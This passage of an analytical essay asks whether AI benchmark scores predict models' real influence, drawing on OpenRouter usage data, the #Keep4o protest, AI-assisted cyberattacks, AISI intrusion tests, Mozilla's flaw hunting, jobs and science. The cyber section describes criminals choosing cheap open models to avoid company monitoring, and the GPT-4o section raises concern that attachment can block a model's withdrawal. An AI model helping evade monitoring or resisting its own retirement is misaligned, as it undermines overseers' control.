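Programmers notice a weak model when their code fails, while almost any model can answer a trivia question. The figures in the second column are lower partly because the small models were left out, much as in the analysis of 26 models. Zhang and colleagues think that part of the drop is real, because traffic became concentrated on a few leading models with similar abilities. Range restriction would lead one to expect such a drop. Even if capability matters a great deal to buyers, it can be a poor guide to which of the leading models they will choose.

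OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by changing a single line of code. Even so, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. OpenRouter's data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which tend to switch more slowly, and AI developers' own products, such as ChatGPT. Most chatbot users get whatever model the chatbot's owner makes the default. For them, the company's distribution determines how many people a model reaches, and a rival with a higher score may not gain any users.

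Even on OpenRouter, the same score can correspond to different amounts of use. A leading model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks of its launch period, although its abilities stay the same. Among 28 leading models still on sale after a year, the typical share had fallen by 91%, but typical revenue had fallen by only 8% because total spending on the platform had grown about twelvefold. To estimate a model's influence from its score, one would also need to know what its rivals could do and how large the market had become.

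### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 had higher benchmark scores, and OpenAI called it its most advanced model. Thousands of people were protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, often describing it as a friend or companion. About 13% said the writer depended on it for work. One creative professional called it a partner in the business and its sudden removal a huge blow. Another user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

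Many people also objected to losing the choice. Lai concludes that the forced change helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights, though the posts show only that the two kinds of complaint occurred together. If Lai is right, some of the anger was about OpenAI's conduct, and removing another popular model in the same way might have caused a similar protest.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most ChatGPT users felt, but the campaign lasted. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end programmers' access to GPT-4o in February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) later sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. About 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in the company, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and how companies govern AI.

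The most successful version of GPT-4o on OpenRouter reached 18% of paid revenue but fell below 1% within a year of its launch. A leading model takes about seven months to lose half its share of role-play usage, compared with nine weeks for programming. People who want a familiar character may have less reason to switch to a model that is better at difficult tasks.

GPT-4o therefore influenced its users, and through them a company's decision, in a way that a capability index would not have predicted. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to stay in service. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* nevertheless sees a safety concern, because people attached to a model may oppose its withdrawal even when there is a good reason for it. A company could measure this opposition directly by withdrawing a model from a random group of users for a week and recording how many complain,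 cancel or switch. Counting posts can't show whether the opposition is widespread or comes from a small, determined group.

### Cyberattacks with cheap models

Criminals also choose models by price and access. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated tools, originally built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

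Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had described the same trend in July. Open models were approaching the leading ones in ability, and criminals could use them without a company monitoring what they did. A strong model with good safeguards may be less useful to a criminal than a weaker one that does whatever its user asks.

This is not clear evidence that weaker models do more harm than stronger ones, because resold access could include the best commercial models. In other security work, the strongest models do things their predecessors could not.

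The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI models could break into a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures what they can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

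Stronger models have also changed results outside tests. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in its Firefox web browser and fixed 22 as a result, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (2026). With the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it found 271 in a later version. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

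These increases weren't due to the better model alone. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla says it also greatly improved its methods. It built a system that ran many searches at once, tested each suspected flaw and discarded duplicates. Once that system existed, switching to a better model was easy and improved every stage. More than 100 people still had to write or review the fixes and related code. To separate the two causes, Mozilla would have to run both models in the finished system on the same version of Firefox.

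Attackers and Mozilla needed different things from a model. An attack on a familiar weakness only requires a model that is good enough, and beyond that point the model's price and number of users matter more than further gains in ability. Finding a flaw that experts have missed for 15 years takes more ability. Lawfare describes a similar split in an evaluation of the open model Kimi 2.5, which was competitive with leading models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

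The distinction may also explain two findings that seem to conflict. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November, officials had seen software companies finding and fixing far more flaws but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Those attacks used old weaknesses, so they did not depend on the newly discovered ones.

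A cheap model may still be capable by past standards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on offensive security tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It repeats the July estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The current highest-scoring model may therefore do little damage itself, but its score gives some indication of how capable the models that anyone can download will later be. This supports the claim that newer generations have more influence, but not the claim that the leading model of each generation has the most.

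### Jobs

Employment changes much more slowly and is harder to connect to scores. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. If scores translated quickly into economic effects, a change that large should be visible in employment.

Evidence from 2026 on whether AI has reduced young people's employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in such jobs since late 2022, but total employment has not clearly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head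 Topics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs where AI can do little of the work.

The Canadian result suggests why a fall in hiring is, on its own, weak evidence of AI's effect. Suppose hiring of young people falls by 12% in the jobs most open to AI and by 10% in the others. If hiring would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, AI accounts for only 2 of the 12 percentage points. This estimate could still be wrong, because higher interest rates, for example, might affect software companies more than restaurants.

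These studies group jobs by how much of the work AI could do. They don't compare employers that use a stronger model with those that use a weaker one, so they can't show how employment varies with a model's score. At most, they help show whether AI as a whole has begun to affect jobs. They seem to suggest that it may have reduced openings for young people in some occupations, without yet causing a large fall in total employment.

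### Science and the wait for testing

In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when early stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

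The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The growing backlog is more persuasive, because people have less reason to imagine it. It also follows from arithmetic. If scientists think of 10 hypotheses a month and can test 4, their backlog grows by 6 a month. If AI doubles the hypotheses to 20 and they can still test only 4, it grows by 16.

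A better model could still raise the number of discoveries by helping the laboratory choose which 4 hypotheses to test each month. If one hypothesis in ten is correct, testing 4 at random produces an average of 0.4 discoveries a month. If the model can pick out a group in which one in four is correct, testing 4 from that group produces an average of 1 discovery a month. A benchmark of how well models rank hypotheses might therefore predict their influence on laboratory science better than a benchmark of how many plausible ideas they produce.

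Other accounts also describe checking ideas as the bottleneck. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, the biggest question for science funders is how to check a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments remain slow and expensive, so advances in AI do not automatically become advances in science. It also reports that few AI discoveries had been confirmed by experiment when it was published. Confirmation should come much faster in fields such as algorithm design, where a computer can check an answer in seconds.

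### Slow adoption and falling prices

People who expect large effects can reasonably reply to the employment figures that organisations take time to adopt new tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect this delay, although they doubt that the effects will be as sudden or as large. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the share of researchers worldwide using AI tools rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. Many people who have a capable model may still be learning how to use it.

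If adoption takes two years, this year's employment figures reflect the models of two years ago, and comparing them with this year's scores will understate the relation between the two. Strenze found a similar delay in people, whose test scores start to predict income only some years into their careers.

Falling prices should also spread AI's effects more widely. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in two years. The fall comes almost entirely from new models, since developers rarely cut the price of old ones. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Scores rose over the same period, but so did the number of tools that use models and the number of tokens models use per task. The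 traffic total doesn't show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from cheaper ones.

The argument that slow adoption delays AI's effects can be used to explain away any missing effect, so testing it requires a prediction about where effects should appear first. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, they should appear first where people can start using a model without permission, training or new equipment. The rise in cyberattacks fits this prediction, because criminals don't need a regulator's approval or a new employment contract. A stronger test would compare similar companies that adopted the same model at different times. If the early adopters still showed no change in output or hiring after several years, delay would no longer be a good explanation.
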